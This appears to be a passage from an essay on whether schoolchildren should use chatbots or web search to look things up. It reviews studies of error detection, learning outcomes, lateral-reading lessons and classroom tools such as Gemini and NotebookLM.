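Searching helped people answer the first two questions, which were about treatments that work. The last two were about treatments that don't work, and many people changed a correct guess to a wrong answer and became much more confident in their answer. After searching, 19 of the 22 people were wrong about traction, and the group's average confidence was 5.5 out of 7. Confidence rose more on the last two questions (about 3.5 points on average) than on the first two (about 2.4), partly because it had started lower.

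The chatbot can't account for all the errors on the traction question, because only one person relied on it alone. Five used only web search, and the other sixteen used both. Over all four questions, people who used only web search were right 77% of the time, and people who used only the chatbot were right 76% of the time. But the chatbot-only users checked their answers much less often. The researchers saw only one attempt to verify an answer in 17 cases.

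However, across all 88 searches, trying to verify an answer had almost no correlation with getting it right (0.03). The most common check was to judge a page by its publisher, which takes little effort. People may also have checked more when the question was harder, which would hide some of the benefit of checking. Teachers should still be cautious about assuming that a pupil who checks an answer will get it right, since a check can be done badly.

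### When the tool is usually right

A chatbot that rarely makes mistakes gives its users little reason to check. If it is wrong 5% of the time and checking an answer takes two minutes, a pupil who checks everything will spend 40 minutes, on average, for each error she finds. She may reasonably decide this isn't worth it for a quiz about the planets. Participants in Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment saw mostly correct answers before the wrong one, as a pupil using a good chatbot normally would. The experiment can't show whether the earlier answers made them careless, because nobody saw the wrong answer first.

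Under the formula, Bender's argument that a more accurate system can do more harm holds only in some cases. If the error rate halves, pupils will accept more wrong answers only if the share of errors they miss more than doubles. Puppart and Aru's students already missed 52%, so their share could not double. For pupils like them, halving the error rate would help at least slightly, even if they never questioned an answer again. A careful class that had missed only 20% of errors could end up worse off, because its share could rise fivefold.

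A tool could instead show people when to check. In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues had 120 adults answer a similar set of car questions using an older model, GPT-3. One group saw measurements marked in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. A second group also saw green marks on the more probable figures, and a third saw plain text. On the question where the model tended to be wrong, 26% of the plain-text group chose correctly, compared with 53% of the red-only group and 58% of the group that saw both colours.

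Highlighting seems to have worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among participants who began with one complicated question, only 2 of the 19 in the plain-text group followed it up usefully. In the groups with highlighting, 5 of 24 did so when the model was reliable and 15 of 31 when it wasn't. This is better than general suspicion because people did most of the extra checking where it was needed. Still, more than four in ten chose the wrong car with a red warning on the screen. The three groups' ratings of the tool's reliability didn't differ significantly, so asking people how much they trusted it would have missed most of the benefit.

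The researchers had also set up the test so that the red marks would appear in the right place. They gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first search on the last question, so the model was uncertain in the same place that it was likely to be wrong. A model may not be uncertain about an outdated fact. In the invented class from the Saturn example, the model gave the old total of 146 a probability of 0.6, so this system would have marked it green.

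### When the teacher misses the error

Teachers know more than their pupils, so they should catch more errors, but there is little evidence on this. Krupp and colleagues cite a trial in which trainee physics teachers wrote exercises with the help of either ChatGPT or a textbook. Those with ChatGPT used its exercises unchanged in 76% of cases. An unchanged exercise may still be a good one, and the trial tested how trainees write exercises, not how they look up facts. But the result suggests that much chatbot text could reach pupils unedited.

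University physics professors interviewed for *How Physics Professors Use and Frame Generative AI Tools* (2025) were more careful. One set exam questions in which students had to find the errors in an AI-generated solution, and said that "you have to actually know the physics". Even professors sometimes have to learn an unfamiliar part of their field, for example when they examine a colleague's students. Primary school teachers, who may cover volcanoes, the Romans and fractions on the same day, have to learn unfamiliar material much more often.

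A teacher's check adds another step to the formula:

wrong answers accepted = error rate × (1 − share the teacher catches) × (1 − share the pupils catch)

Suppose a teacher uses a chatbot to write the answers to a 20-question worksheet, and 5% of its answers are wrong. Each worksheet then has one error on average. If she catches 80% of the errors, an average of one remains for every five worksheets. If 30 pupils believe everything on the worksheet, they pick up an average of six false beliefs per worksheet between them. If the pupils had looked up the same 20 answers with the chatbot themselves and caught half of the errors, they would have picked up 15. In this invented example, the class is better off with the teacher's worksheet as long as she catches more than half of the errors.

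A teacher's mistake on a worksheet reaches the whole class. When pupils look things up separately, one may get a different number and ask why. With the worksheet, all thirty get the same wrong number from someone they have good reason to trust, so they are less likely to question it than if they had seen it in a chat window. The teacher may also reuse the worksheet next year or share it with colleagues.

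A pupil can lose a mark for a correct answer if the answer key is wrong. This would happen if the key gave Saturn 146 moons and a girl wrote 293 because she had checked NASA's list. Brookings' *Helping kids question what AI tells them* (2026), a tip sheet for parents, warns that children who believe AI without question can "lose trust in reliable sources". The girl could also lose some trust in reliable sources, even if she had never used a chatbot.

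## What students learn from an answer compared with a search

A pupil who gets the right number of Saturn's moons from a chatbot may still learn less than one who has to sort through conflicting totals, which is why Bender objects even to a chatbot that never makes a mistake. But a pupil who searches can also spend ten minutes on three web pages and come away with only an outdated number.

Researchers have compared learning from a chatbot's answer with learning from a search by giving people the same topic and different tools. The participants were adults, mostly university students or people paid to take part in online studies. The researchers measured learning in different ways, from quizzes to written advice, which seems to explain some of the disagreement in their results.

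### Eight days with ChatGPT or Google

In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) randomly assigned 80 adults to learn about nutrition and meal planning with either ChatGPT or Google. Each morning for eight days, participants received a subtopic, such as how to eat healthily while travelling. They researched it for at least ten minutes, then wrote a diary entry about how they had done so. The Google users added "-ai" to every query, which removed the AI Overviews.

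The final test had 13 questions worth 17 points in total. Some questions asked for facts, some asked participants to apply or judge what they had learned, and one asked for a three-day meal plan. The ChatGPT group averaged 11.62 points and the Google group 12.86. The gap of about 0.55 standard deviations would be a moderate effect if real, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). That p-value appears to come from a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.14.

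Only 14 of the 40 ChatGPT users and 21 of the 40 Google users completed the study. Some dropped out, and the researchers removed others whose diary entries were consistently poor. Random assignment made the groups comparable at the start, but the people who finished may not have been. The true gap could be larger if frustrated ChatGPT users left and those who stayed were unusually keen, or smaller if the people who left felt they had already learned enough.

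Mittal and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT users did worse especially on "higher-order critical learning", meaning applying and evaluating ideas. This conclusion rests mainly on two multiple-choice questions. On one, which asked participants to interpret a nutrition label, the Google group rose from 62% correct before the experiment to 95% after it, while the ChatGPT group fell from 64% to 57%. On the other, which compared animal and plant protein, 57% of the Google group and 21% of the ChatGPT group (three people) answered correctly. The researchers tested all nine multiple-choice questions separately, and neither difference would still be statistically significant after the usual correction for running nine tests.

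#### The two explanations

Mittal and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower scores. The first is that ChatGPT tended to give finished products instead of principles. A participant who asked how much of each macronutrient (carbohydrate, protein and fat) a balanced meal needs got a meal plan and an offer of a grocery list. A Google user with nearly the same question found a dietitian's blog that gave the recommended percentages. ChatGPT users also complained that they had no real nutrition labels to practise on, and that its answers were written as if everyone eats meat. These complaints fit the two questions that ChatGPT users did badly on, but they concern content, which a better chatbot or a better question might fix.

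The other explanation is that people search differently when they are having a conversation. They start with narrow, personal questions, explore less, and leave the chatbot to select the information. The diaries show large differences:

| Behaviour | ChatGPT entries | Google entries |
|---|---|---|
| Began with a narrow question | 33% | 4% |
| Browsed without a specific question | 9% | 44% |
| Chose information by its credibility | 0% | 31% |
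| Checked it against another source | 3% | 19% |
| Took away facts or principles | 66% | 97% |
| Took away a product, such as a meal plan | 47% | 6% |

The percentages come from 98 ChatGPT entries and 140 Google entries, and people don't write down everything they do. Mittal and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as measurements and do not claim that the behaviours caused the test scores. In both groups, nearly nine in ten entries reported that the writer was satisfied in the end, so most of the ChatGPT users seem to have got what they wanted.

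### Written advice as a measure of learning

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants for *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (October 2025). *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the main ones. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden, looked up how to do it with ChatGPT or Google, and wrote the friend some advice. Across the experiments, people who learned from a model's summary spent less time learning than people who used web search, said they had learned fewer new things, and wrote shorter advice that was more like everyone else's.

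To test whether Google users had simply found better material, Melumad and Yun showed 1,979 people the same results, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. They also compared Google's links with Google's own AI Overview, and tried adding live web links to the summaries. The differences remained. Another 1,501 people, who rated advice without knowing its source, found the advice based on summaries less helpful and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

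These are strong results about advice, but advice is an indirect measure of knowledge. The summary readers also spent less time writing, and their pay didn't depend on the quality of what they wrote, so someone who read a list of gardening tips may have known as much as a searcher but not bothered to write it all down. A quiz would have helped to distinguish less knowledge from less effort. Melumad and Yun conclude only that learning from summaries "can, at times" limit deeper knowledge.

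An earlier experiment had a similar result. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, gave 91 students at a German university 20 minutes to find out whether nanoparticles in sunscreen are a health risk, using either Google or ChatGPT. The students then wrote, without notes, a recommendation to an imaginary friend. The researchers counted how many of seven relevant points, such as the danger of inhaling particles from a spray, each student mentioned. The Google users averaged 1.87 points and the ChatGPT users 1.20, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations.

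That experiment used GPT-3.5 in spring 2023, so it is weak evidence about the quality of today's answers. Students also scored higher for covering more points, so if GPT-3.5 rarely mentioned sprays, its users would have lost that point however hard they thought. The two groups still reached a similar mix of conclusions, which is some evidence that a chatbot doesn't lead everyone to the same answer.

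### Experiments in which search had no advantage

The most direct challenge to the claim comes from *Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, August 2026). The experiment was preregistered, so the researchers published their hypotheses and design before collecting data. They expected chatbot users to learn less. They gave each of 194 adults one of four debated topics, including school uniforms and whether to ban bottled water. Participants listed arguments for and against, researched the topic with a search engine or a chatbot running GPT-5 mini, and then listed arguments again and explained their own position.

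Search users added 2.58 new arguments on average and chatbot users 2.77. On a four-point scale for quality of reasoning, search users scored 2.85 and chatbot users 2.82. Neither difference was close to statistically significant. Judging by the standard errors, search is unlikely to have had a true advantage of more than about 0.4 of an argument, so we can be fairly confident that it had no large benefit on this task.

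The task may have been too easy to reveal a difference. Most people have heard the arguments about school uniforms, and participants tended not to repeat the ones they had listed before, so some of the "new" arguments were probably already familiar to them. The chatbot users also spent longer on their research, about eight minutes compared with five and a half. Yu and colleagues can't tell whether this was because they were more engaged or because the replies were long.

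In one of the few tests of what people remember later, Akgun and Toker (2025, *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps*) assigned 123 university students in a data privacy course to work with ChatGPT, Google, an electronic textbook or no tool. The students took a quiz without their tools after each of three tasks and another test three weeks after the last task. The table gives average scores out of 100 for the first two tasks.

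| Tool | Basic facts, at once | Basic facts, later | Applying them, at once | Applying them, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 82.6 | 65.5 | 67.9 | 64.5 |
| Google | 79.1 | 67.8 | 66.6 | 63.1 |
| E-textbook | 66.0 | 67.6 | 60.8 | 61.3 |
| None | 60.2 | 59.3 | 47.7 | 45.9 |

On basic facts, ChatGPT users lost 17 points and Google users 11, while the textbook users lost nothing. Google users also forgot a lot, and both groups ended up roughly level with the textbook group, so these losses don't prove that easy answers are harder to remember. The statistical test that found different patterns of forgetting covered all four groups together, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT users forgot more than Google users. On the third task, evaluating a privacy policy and suggesting improvements, all four groups scored between 41 and 46 at first, with no significant differences.

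Every student had also attended a 50-minute class before each task, so the experiment is a poor test of what a pupil learns by looking something up at home. It is closer than the other studies, though, to how a school would use a chatbot.

### Using a chatbot with search, or as a tutor

People outside experiments can use both tools, and the results for the combination are more favourable to chatbots. Bink and colleagues summarise *Search+Chat*, a 2025 experiment by Yang, Urgo, Arguello and Capra, in which an interface combining the two led to more learning immediately after the task. The participants interacted with fewer search results, and many said they used the chat to avoid searching. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reading several sources is what makes people learn.

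*Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* (Ma, Yue and Li, 2026) compared using a chatbot, web search or both among 96 vocational college students aged 18 to 25. The students worked on a problem about the rules for returning goods bought online, then on a similar one. On the second problem, those with both tools averaged 87.0 out of 100, those with web search 81.7, and those with only a chatbot 77.0. Students with both tools did better than those with either one alone, but the difference between the chatbot and web search groups was not significant.

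The scoring probably favoured the groups that had web search. Raters marked the quality of students' sources as well as the accuracy of their answers, and students with only the chatbot couldn't open outside web pages. All the students could also use their tools for the second problem. The scores therefore show how well people work with a chatbot or a search engine, but pupils can't use either in an exam.

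Chatbot modes such as Google's Guided Learning are designed to teach step by step, which might avoid the problem of ready-made answers. The nearest evidence comes from medical and nursing education and similar fields. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a review of randomised trials, pooled 12 studies of personalised learning aids built on language models, with 955 participants. Students who used the aids scored 0.53 standard deviations higher on knowledge tests. That is a large benefit for an educational tool, but the reviewers rate the certainty as very low because the results varied so much. They estimate that the effect in a new study could range from large and negative (−0.81) to very large and positive (1.88).

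*The calculator analogy* cites four other large reviews from 2025 that also found generally positive effects of language models on achievement. None of this contradicts Melumad and Yun, because the reviews mostly compare chatbots with ordinary lessons, not with searching. A student can gain more from a chatbot than from ordinary lessons and still gain less than she would have from searching.

### Why searching might teach more

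Yun, who teaches marketing at New Mexico State University (NMSU), told the university that searchers have to write queries, compare sources and combine the results, whereas a chatbot's summary does most of this for them. This proposed explanation combines three possible causes: searchers see more sources, work harder and compare more. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

Of the possible explanations for the difference in learning, seeing more sources has the weakest support. Melumad and Yun still found a difference when everyone had the same facts, so the facts people see can't be the whole cause. Participants in *Search+Chat* used fewer results and learned more.

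Effort may explain part of the difference in the quality of the advice. Stadler and colleagues asked students how demanding the research had been, and ChatGPT users gave lower ratings than Google users on all three scales. The largest difference was on the scale meant to measure effort put into understanding, where Google users averaged 4.8 out of 7 and ChatGPT users 3.1. In an exploratory analysis, the estimated effect on the quality of the advice through this scale was 0.15. The remaining effect was larger, at 0.19, but not statistically significant, so effort may not account for the whole difference. The scale may also partly measure confusion, because one of its statements was about how difficult it was to connect the main ideas.

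More effort does not by itself make students learn more. Among the Chinese vocational students, those who found the work more demanding did slightly worse. The group with both tools found the work less demanding than the group with only web search, finished sooner and scored higher.

Comparing sources seems the most promising remaining explanation. Ma and colleagues tracked students' eye movements and found that those who spent a larger share of their time looking at evidence about sources did better on the second problem, as did those who tried to check one source against another. This held after accounting for which tools the students had. But raters gave marks for good sources, so students who paid attention to sources were bound to do well. Careful students may also compare more and score higher for other reasons.

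A better test would give everyone the same chatbot and the same facts, have half of them compare two sources before answering, and test them all a few weeks later without the tools. If comparing made no difference, that would be strong evidence against the idea that searchers learn more because they compare sources. It would also count against this idea if searchers still learned more than chatbot users who had compared just as much, since something else would have to explain the gap.

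The vocational students with only a chatbot finished the two problems in 24 minutes, compared with 29 for those with web search. A chatbot user might end up knowing more than a searcher, but only by spending the five minutes saved on the subject, for example by asking why Saturn has so many moons.

### From adults to schoolchildren

None of these comparisons used schoolchildren. Everyone who finished the nutrition study was over 25, and the students in the other experiments were at university or vocational college. The studies were also short. Participants researched for a few minutes in Yu and colleagues' study and for 20 minutes in Stadler and colleagues', and the nutrition study lasted only eight days. The longest delay before a test was three weeks, in Akgun and Toker's study, so this work does not show whether years of asking chatbots would leave a pupil knowing less.

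The topics also matter, because nutrition, gardening and sunscreen are broad subjects with a lot to compare. Many questions that pupils look up have one short answer, such as the boiling point of water, and pupils gain little from reading four pages that all give the same answer.

Children could also benefit more than adults from chatbots. Stadler and colleagues draw on a theory that people learn best from tasks of medium difficulty, because easy tasks don't make them think and very hard ones overload them. Searching for 20 minutes was apparently manageable for German university students. For children as young as those Druin and colleagues studied, searching may be too hard, and they could learn more from reading a short chatbot answer with a teacher who asks what it means.

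## Whether checking can be taught or built into the tool

The case for supervised use depends on whether pupils can learn to check a chatbot's answers, or whether schools can choose tools that help them check. The strongest evidence on teaching comes from a 2019 trial in which pupils checked websites, and it is unclear how well the method carries over to chatbots.

### Lateral reading

When fact-checkers come across an unfamiliar website, they almost immediately open new tabs to look up the organisation behind it on other sites, rather than reading the website closely first. Researchers call this lateral reading. *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) reports that in earlier work at Stanford University, historians and undergraduates fell for suspect websites far more easily than fact-checkers did.

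In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) tested six lessons that teach lateral reading to high school pupils. One lesson starts with the website of the Against Malaria Foundation. The teacher stays on the page and points out features that might make pupils suspicious, such as the dot-com address, the plain design and the red tabs asking for money. Groups of pupils then leave the site and find out that the foundation is a well-respected British charity. In the next example, a doctor with over 280,000 followers posts a health claim with a link to an article. The post looks authoritative until pupils search for his name and learn that the US Food and Drug Administration has warned him three times about illegal claims for his products.

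The trial ran in the six high schools of an urban district in the American Midwest. Education Week (2020) reported that researchers randomly chose half the schools to teach the lessons, while the others taught their usual government course. The 271 pupils who had the lessons improved significantly more than the 228 who didn't. The first group's scores doubled, according to Andrews, but they earned only half the available points, so they must have started with about a quarter. The tasks included judging a climate website funded by fossil-fuel companies, and deciding whether to trust a Wikipedia entry or a page with a university address.

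This is better evidence than most in the field, because the pupils' own teachers gave the lessons in ordinary classes and the comparison schools were chosen at random. But with only six schools, a single unusually good school could affect the result. The researchers designed both the lessons and the test, and Google's charitable arm paid for the study. Pupils took the final test at the end of the semester, so it can't show how long the improvement lasted.

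A shorter lesson may have no lasting effect. Nygren and Efimova (2025), in *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, followed 459 pupils at a Swedish school. Some classes spent about half an hour learning to fact-check news items and then discussed them with their teacher. Three months later, these pupils were not significantly better at telling credible news from misleading news, and they didn't report using digital checking tools more often. An earlier study of the same workshop had found an effect of 0.65 standard deviations soon afterwards. The researchers had planned for 1,000 pupils and even then expected to detect only effects of about 0.33 or more. They could therefore have missed a small lasting benefit, but they would probably have detected the original effect if it had lasted in full.

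Lateral reading also works less well for people who know little about the subject. Nygren and Efimova cite research in which such people left the page, as advised, but ended up relying on low-quality sources. For example, a pupil who checks a total of 146 moons against three old pages will find the same outdated number on each.

Chatbots make the method harder to apply. A pupil can look up the reputation of a website's owner, but a chatbot's answer may draw on several sites or on none, and its only identifiable owner is a company such as OpenAI. The pupil has to check the individual claims instead. Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* describes a 60-minute Stanford lesson on using lateral reading to do this, and in the Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims* pupils investigate a chatbot's statements. The Digital Inquiry Group grew out of the Stanford team that ran the 2019 trial,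 but that trial supports the new lessons only indirectly.

In *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, Wineburg and Ziv (2025) describe a pilot study in which their group asked students to evaluate a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources. One student wrote approvingly that it "gave a detailed response". Wineburg and Ziv think a few hours of teaching can get students to pay more attention to where information comes from, and their group is experimenting with lessons on asking a chatbot for its sources. They are wary of going too fast, and compare much current AI teaching to putting pupils in a racing car before they have a licence.

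### Lessons about chatbots

The most encouraging school study of chatbot lessons is the French one by Clerc and colleagues. Pupils aged 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop on how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. They practised predicting whether a question would get a satisfactory answer, trying it, and then improving the question or asking another. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the researchers didn't tell the pupils that half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. A comparison group did the same problems without the workshop.

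| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a vague prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a vague prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The pupils who attended the workshop seem to have become more selective, not just more suspicious. They rejected more of the vague prompts, while the difference for good prompts was small enough to be chance. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. However, their final scores were only slightly higher, and the groups may have differed from the start because the school assigned whole classes by timetable. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and they may have been less keen than those who took it.

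The main limitation for looking things up is that a follow-up question goes back to the same chatbot, so it helps more with a vague answer than an outdated one. Clerc and colleagues deliberately excluded checking facts against outside sources from both the workshop and the test.

A short text helped much less than the workshop. Puppart and Aru randomly assigned their 36 Estonian students to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer version that also explained how it works, what its risks are and how to use it wisely. The longer text took an average of 3.4 minutes more to read. Its readers accepted 49% of the wrong solutions, compared with 56% in the other group, but with so few students, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 27-point reduction to a 13-point increase. Readers of the longer text also rejected more of the correct solutions, 37% compared with 19%, and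 this result was clearer.

If a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, pupils who behaved like the readers of the longer text would, in every hundred answers, accept 2.4 wrong ones instead of 2.8 and reject 35 correct ones instead of 18. Rejecting a correct answer does little harm if the pupil looks it up somewhere reliable, but it wastes time, and she may replace it with a wrong one. The readers also felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely, so they would probably have given the text good feedback.

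Puppart and Aru point out that short texts had reduced over-reliance in two earlier experiments with other AI systems. But researchers at TRR 318, a research centre at Paderborn University in Germany, found that urging people to distrust an AI system's advice tended to make them worse at classifying geometric shapes. General warnings may make people reject more advice, whether it is right or wrong. The French pupils spent part of their workshop practising on particular answers, which could explain why they did better, although the studies differed in too many other ways to be sure.

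#### What American schools are teaching

*The trick to getting kids to stop trusting AI* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026) describes lessons that US schools were introducing in August 2026. A course in Charleston warns pupils about invented studies and against sharing personal information with AI tools. Ray Knauer, who teaches a high school research class there, plans to use examples of bias and hallucination to start discussions. Utah's AI education specialist led training for over 7,000 teachers in a year, almost a third of the state's public school teachers. The training begins with how AI works, bias, hallucinations, ethics and privacy, and teachers can then train on particular tools. For younger children, a Utah official suggests simple conversations about how people, programs and robots can all lie.

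Gecker and Bynum report how many people the training reached, but not whether anyone accepted fewer wrong answers afterwards. AI for Education, the company that trains Charleston's teachers, relies on the French study. Its *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI* calls the results "an initial proof point" for short training and acknowledges that the study was small and the gains modest. That description is fair, but the study tested a different workshop from the company's.

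These courses also cover many topics, and one that covers bias, privacy, ethics and prompts in a few hours may leave little time for practising checks. When Wineburg's group piloted its lessons with 441 pupils, it learned mainly to teach fewer strategies more thoroughly, and it revised the lessons to spend more time on lateral reading.

A district could test fairly cheaply whether its course works. It could give pupils twenty chatbot answers before and after the course, a few of them wrong, and count the wrong answers they accept and the correct ones they reject. Classes that take the course later in the year could serve as a comparison group. *Learning to Use AI for Learning* (2025) measured prompting ability and confidence in 111 secondary pupils in East Asia, but these don't show whether a pupil can spot an error. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific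 Issues?* (2026) is a better model because it logged how often each student in an experiment on climate change lessons checked an AI claim against the sources provided.

Official guidance in the US leaves most of these choices to schools. La Nación's *LOCALIZE IT*, an Associated Press guide for journalists, counts 37 states with AI guidance for schools, none of it binding. The guidance typically doesn't define AI literacy or explain how to teach it. Utah law, however, requires every district to have an AI policy by July 2027. In June 2026 the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published the AILit Framework, which includes lesson plans for different ages. According to the research group RAND, 35% of US district leaders said they had provided AI training for students, while 80% of students said their teachers had not explicitly taught them how to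 use AI for schoolwork.

### Checking one answer

Suppose a pupil is making a poster about Saturn. She reads in a chatbot's answer that Saturn has 285 confirmed moons, more than any other planet, and that astronomers announced 128 of them in March 2025. The answer links to the Space Daily article from August 2026.

The answer contains three claims, and any of them could be wrong while the others are right. She starts with the total, which matters most because she wants it in large figures at the top of the poster. She opens the link, presses Ctrl+F (Command+F on a Mac) to search the page, and types "285". The headline gives the number of confirmed moons of Saturn as "at least 285", so the page supports the number, but the chatbot left out the words "at least", which suggest that the total could be higher. She also notes the date.

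If the search had found nothing, she could have tried "moons", in case the page gave the number in another form. If the claim still wasn't on the page, it could still be true, but she would need another source. Brookings similarly advises parents to be sceptical of any claim if the chatbot can't provide a real source that they can find themselves.

Next she looks for an independent source, one that didn't get its number from the same place. A second news story about the same discovery would probably repeat 285. The list from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory has 460 moons in total, 167 of them around bodies other than Saturn, which leaves 293 for Saturn. The list is more up to date than the article, so she writes "293 (December 2026)" on her poster. The same subtraction confirms the second claim, because no other planet can have more than 167. She doesn't need the third claim, so she leaves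 it out instead of checking it.

All this might take five minutes, which is too long to spend on every answer. A rough rule is that a check is worth the time if

*p* × *c* × *L* > *t*

where *p* is the chance that the claim is wrong, *c* is the chance that the check would reveal the error, *L* is the time lost if the error gets through, and *t* is the time the check takes. If 5% of such claims are wrong and the check catches 80% of errors, a five-minute check pays off only when an error would cost more than 125 minutes. Few mistakes on a poster cost that much. But the number of moons changes often, so the pupil might reasonably put the chance of an error at 30%, and then the threshold falls to about 21 minutes. A teacher who is writing a worksheet for 30 pupils should check even at 5%, because if each pupil later needs five minutes to unlearn a mistake, the class loses 150 minutes.

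Some errors do harm that can't be measured in lost minutes, so nobody should rely on one chatbot answer for the dose of a medicine or a deadline for registering to vote. The rule also leaves out the value of practice, so a teacher has good reason to have beginners check answers that wouldn't otherwise be worth checking.

*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) takes a similar approach with researchers. It argues that students waste time by checking everything equally and should match their effort to the tool and the task. It makes an exception for references generated by a general-purpose language model, saying students should verify every one because models invent them so often.

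Asking the question differently can reduce the need for checking, at least on disputed subjects. Wineburg and Ziv cite Mike Caulfield, a specialist in online information, who gets better responses by asking a chatbot to weigh the evidence for and against a claim rather than give a simple answer. The response is then more likely to include disagreement among experts. This wouldn't help with an outdated total, since there is no disagreement to report.

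### Tools that do some of the checking

When Google opened Gemini to school accounts of all ages, it added an automatic check for users under 18. Neowin's *Google brings Gemini to all Workspace for Education subscribers* reports that the first time a younger user asks a factual question, a feature called double-check compares the answer with Google Search results. This could catch an invented moon, because a search would find no mention of it. It is less likely to catch an outdated total that thousands of old pages repeat. If the check runs automatically only once, it mainly shows pupils that they can check answers, and they have to remember to do so for later questions.

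#### Answers from the teacher's own documents

A teacher can also restrict which sources the tool uses. NotebookLM, another Google product, answers questions about documents the user supplies. *Building AI tailored for education, with educators in the lead* (Mennuti, 2026) says that a teacher can lock pupils' screens to NotebookLM during a lesson so that they work from approved research material. The model still writes the answer, but retrieval takes its passages from, say, three articles the teacher has chosen instead of from the whole web.

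Checking is much easier when the chatbot answers only from three articles the teacher has chosen. The teacher knows what the articles say, and a pupil who doubts an answer has only three places to look. It also brings back some of the protection of a textbook, since an adult has chosen the sources. However, the model can still misread a passage or leave out a condition, and if the teacher supplies a textbook chapter from 2023, an answer that matches it will give the outdated figure of 146 moons for Saturn. Pupils also lose much of the benefit of a search tool, because they can't find anything the teacher didn't include. If they ask about something else, the chatbot's best response is to say that the documents don't cover it.

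Mennuti, who works on Google Classroom, describes these features but gives no error rates. The features also cost money. The screen lock requires a paid edition of Google's school software and a Chromebook for the teacher and every pupil.

#### Guided Learning and the "High Risk" rating

Guided Learning is meant to make pupils think by giving them questions and hints before an answer. But the same kind of language model writes the hints, so they can contain the same errors as a direct answer. A pupil could work carefully through a series of questions based on an outdated number, and she might believe the result more firmly because she reached it herself.

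Torney's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* explains that pupils can easily switch out of Guided Learning, and that Gemini will then write whole essays or complete their homework. This was one reason Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute rated the school version of Gemini "High Risk" in January 2026. The institute also objected that Gemini treats a sixth grader and a high school senior the same. Its most serious complaint was about mental health. In tests on 13 topics, Gemini missed signs of psychosis and mania, and sometimes described symptoms as strengths, such as a "superpower". The institute gave the AI features in ordinary Google Search its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk", partly because they completed all 180 homework assignments it tried.

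The rating is weak evidence about how often Gemini gets school facts wrong, because Torney's reasons concern other failures. It is stronger evidence against treating Guided Learning as a safeguard when no adult enforces it.

Torney reports no reply from Google to the rating. Mennuti's June announcement doesn't mention the rating, but it addresses one of the complaints. Google was preparing a control that would let teachers stop pupils from switching out of Guided Learning during class, under the same conditions as the NotebookLM lock.

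#### Tools that make the user judge

In their experiment with deliberately wrong AI overviews, Bink and colleagues also tested how well a questioning tool protects people from errors. One group had only search links, another also had the wrong overview, and a third had both plus a "copilot", a chatbot that did not answer the medical question but coached people in lateral reading and other ways of judging sources.

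| Group | Correct answers | Opened at least one result |
|---|---|---|
| Links only | 65.9% | 85.2% |
| Links and wrong overview | 43.2% | 64.2% |
| Links, wrong overview and copilot | 52.2% | 42.4% |

The copilot group did nine points better than the group with only the overview, but a difference of that size could easily be chance with 80 or 90 people in each group. The last column suggests why the copilot didn't help more. It talked people through checking for about three minutes on average, usually before they searched, but many seem to have stopped there, as fewer than half then opened a page. Across the whole experiment, 62% of those who opened a result answered correctly, compared with 40% of those who didn't.

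Some participants liked being made to think, while others found it exasperating. One told the copilot, "if i knew that i wouldnt need you". A child doing homework would probably be no more patient. The participants also earned a fixed fee for a task they expected to take about seven minutes, so they had little reason to carry on after a long chat. A copilot that could read the search results and direct people to a particular page might do better, but this one received only what people typed to it.

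In a simpler design, people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this on trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read twelve classroom scenarios and, for each, chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group saw the AI advice before answering. Another answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answers. Half the advice was misleading. In one scenario, for example, a pupil rarely spoke in whole-class discussions but took notes, finished the work and took part in other ways. The misleading advice was that the pupil wasn't engaged and that the teacher should call on pupils at random.

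When the advice was misleading, those who had answered first had 1.9 times the odds of a correct final answer. For example, if half of the other group's answers were correct, about 66% of theirs would be. They were also much less likely to copy the misleading advice in full. When the advice was sound, they did slightly worse, with odds 0.82 times as high, though this difference could be due to chance.

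The possible loss on sound advice matters because real chatbots are right far more than half the time. Suppose answering first raises accuracy from 50% to 66% when the advice is misleading and lowers it from 80% to 77% when the advice is sound. People would then gain overall only if more than about 16% of the advice was misleading. With a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, they would make slightly more mistakes. If there is no loss on sound advice, answering first helps at any error rate. Yan's experiment was too small to tell whether there is a loss.

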